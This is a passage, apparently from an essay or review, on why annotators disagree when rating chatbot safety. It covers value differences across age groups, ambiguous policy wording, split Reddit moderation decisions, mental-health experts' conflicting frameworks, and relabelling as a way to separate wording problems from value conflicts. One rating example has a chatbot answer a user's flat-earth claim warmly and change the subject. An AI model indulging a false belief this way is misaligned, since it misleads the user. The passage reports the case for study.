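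Some ratings differed by social group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and then talked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to rate this as unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues treat such patterns as differences in values and warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks.

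The example also shows that values are hard to separate from ambiguity, because a chatbot changes the subject both in this conversation and in the ambiguous ones. The method identifies which features are associated with a rating, but not why. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between values and ambiguity is often unclear, and that clarifying a policy may mean choosing between people's values.

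Other work has found the same mixture of causes. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined cases where two Reddit moderators made opposite decisions. Some were routine corrections, but others involved trolling or organised interference from another community, where the user's intent was unclear. CoPE's developers excluded criteria that depend on intent, so their tests leave out a type of case that divides experienced moderators. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about the safety of chatbot answers because they worked from different professional frameworks, so more careful labelling would not have removed the disagreement.

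An operator can learn more by clarifying the policy's text and asking the same people to label the items again. If most of them now agree, the old wording probably caused the disagreement. If they understand the new text but still object to the labels it requires, the operator has to decide whose view the policy should express. Until then, a model's score on those items shows only how often it matches the majority label.
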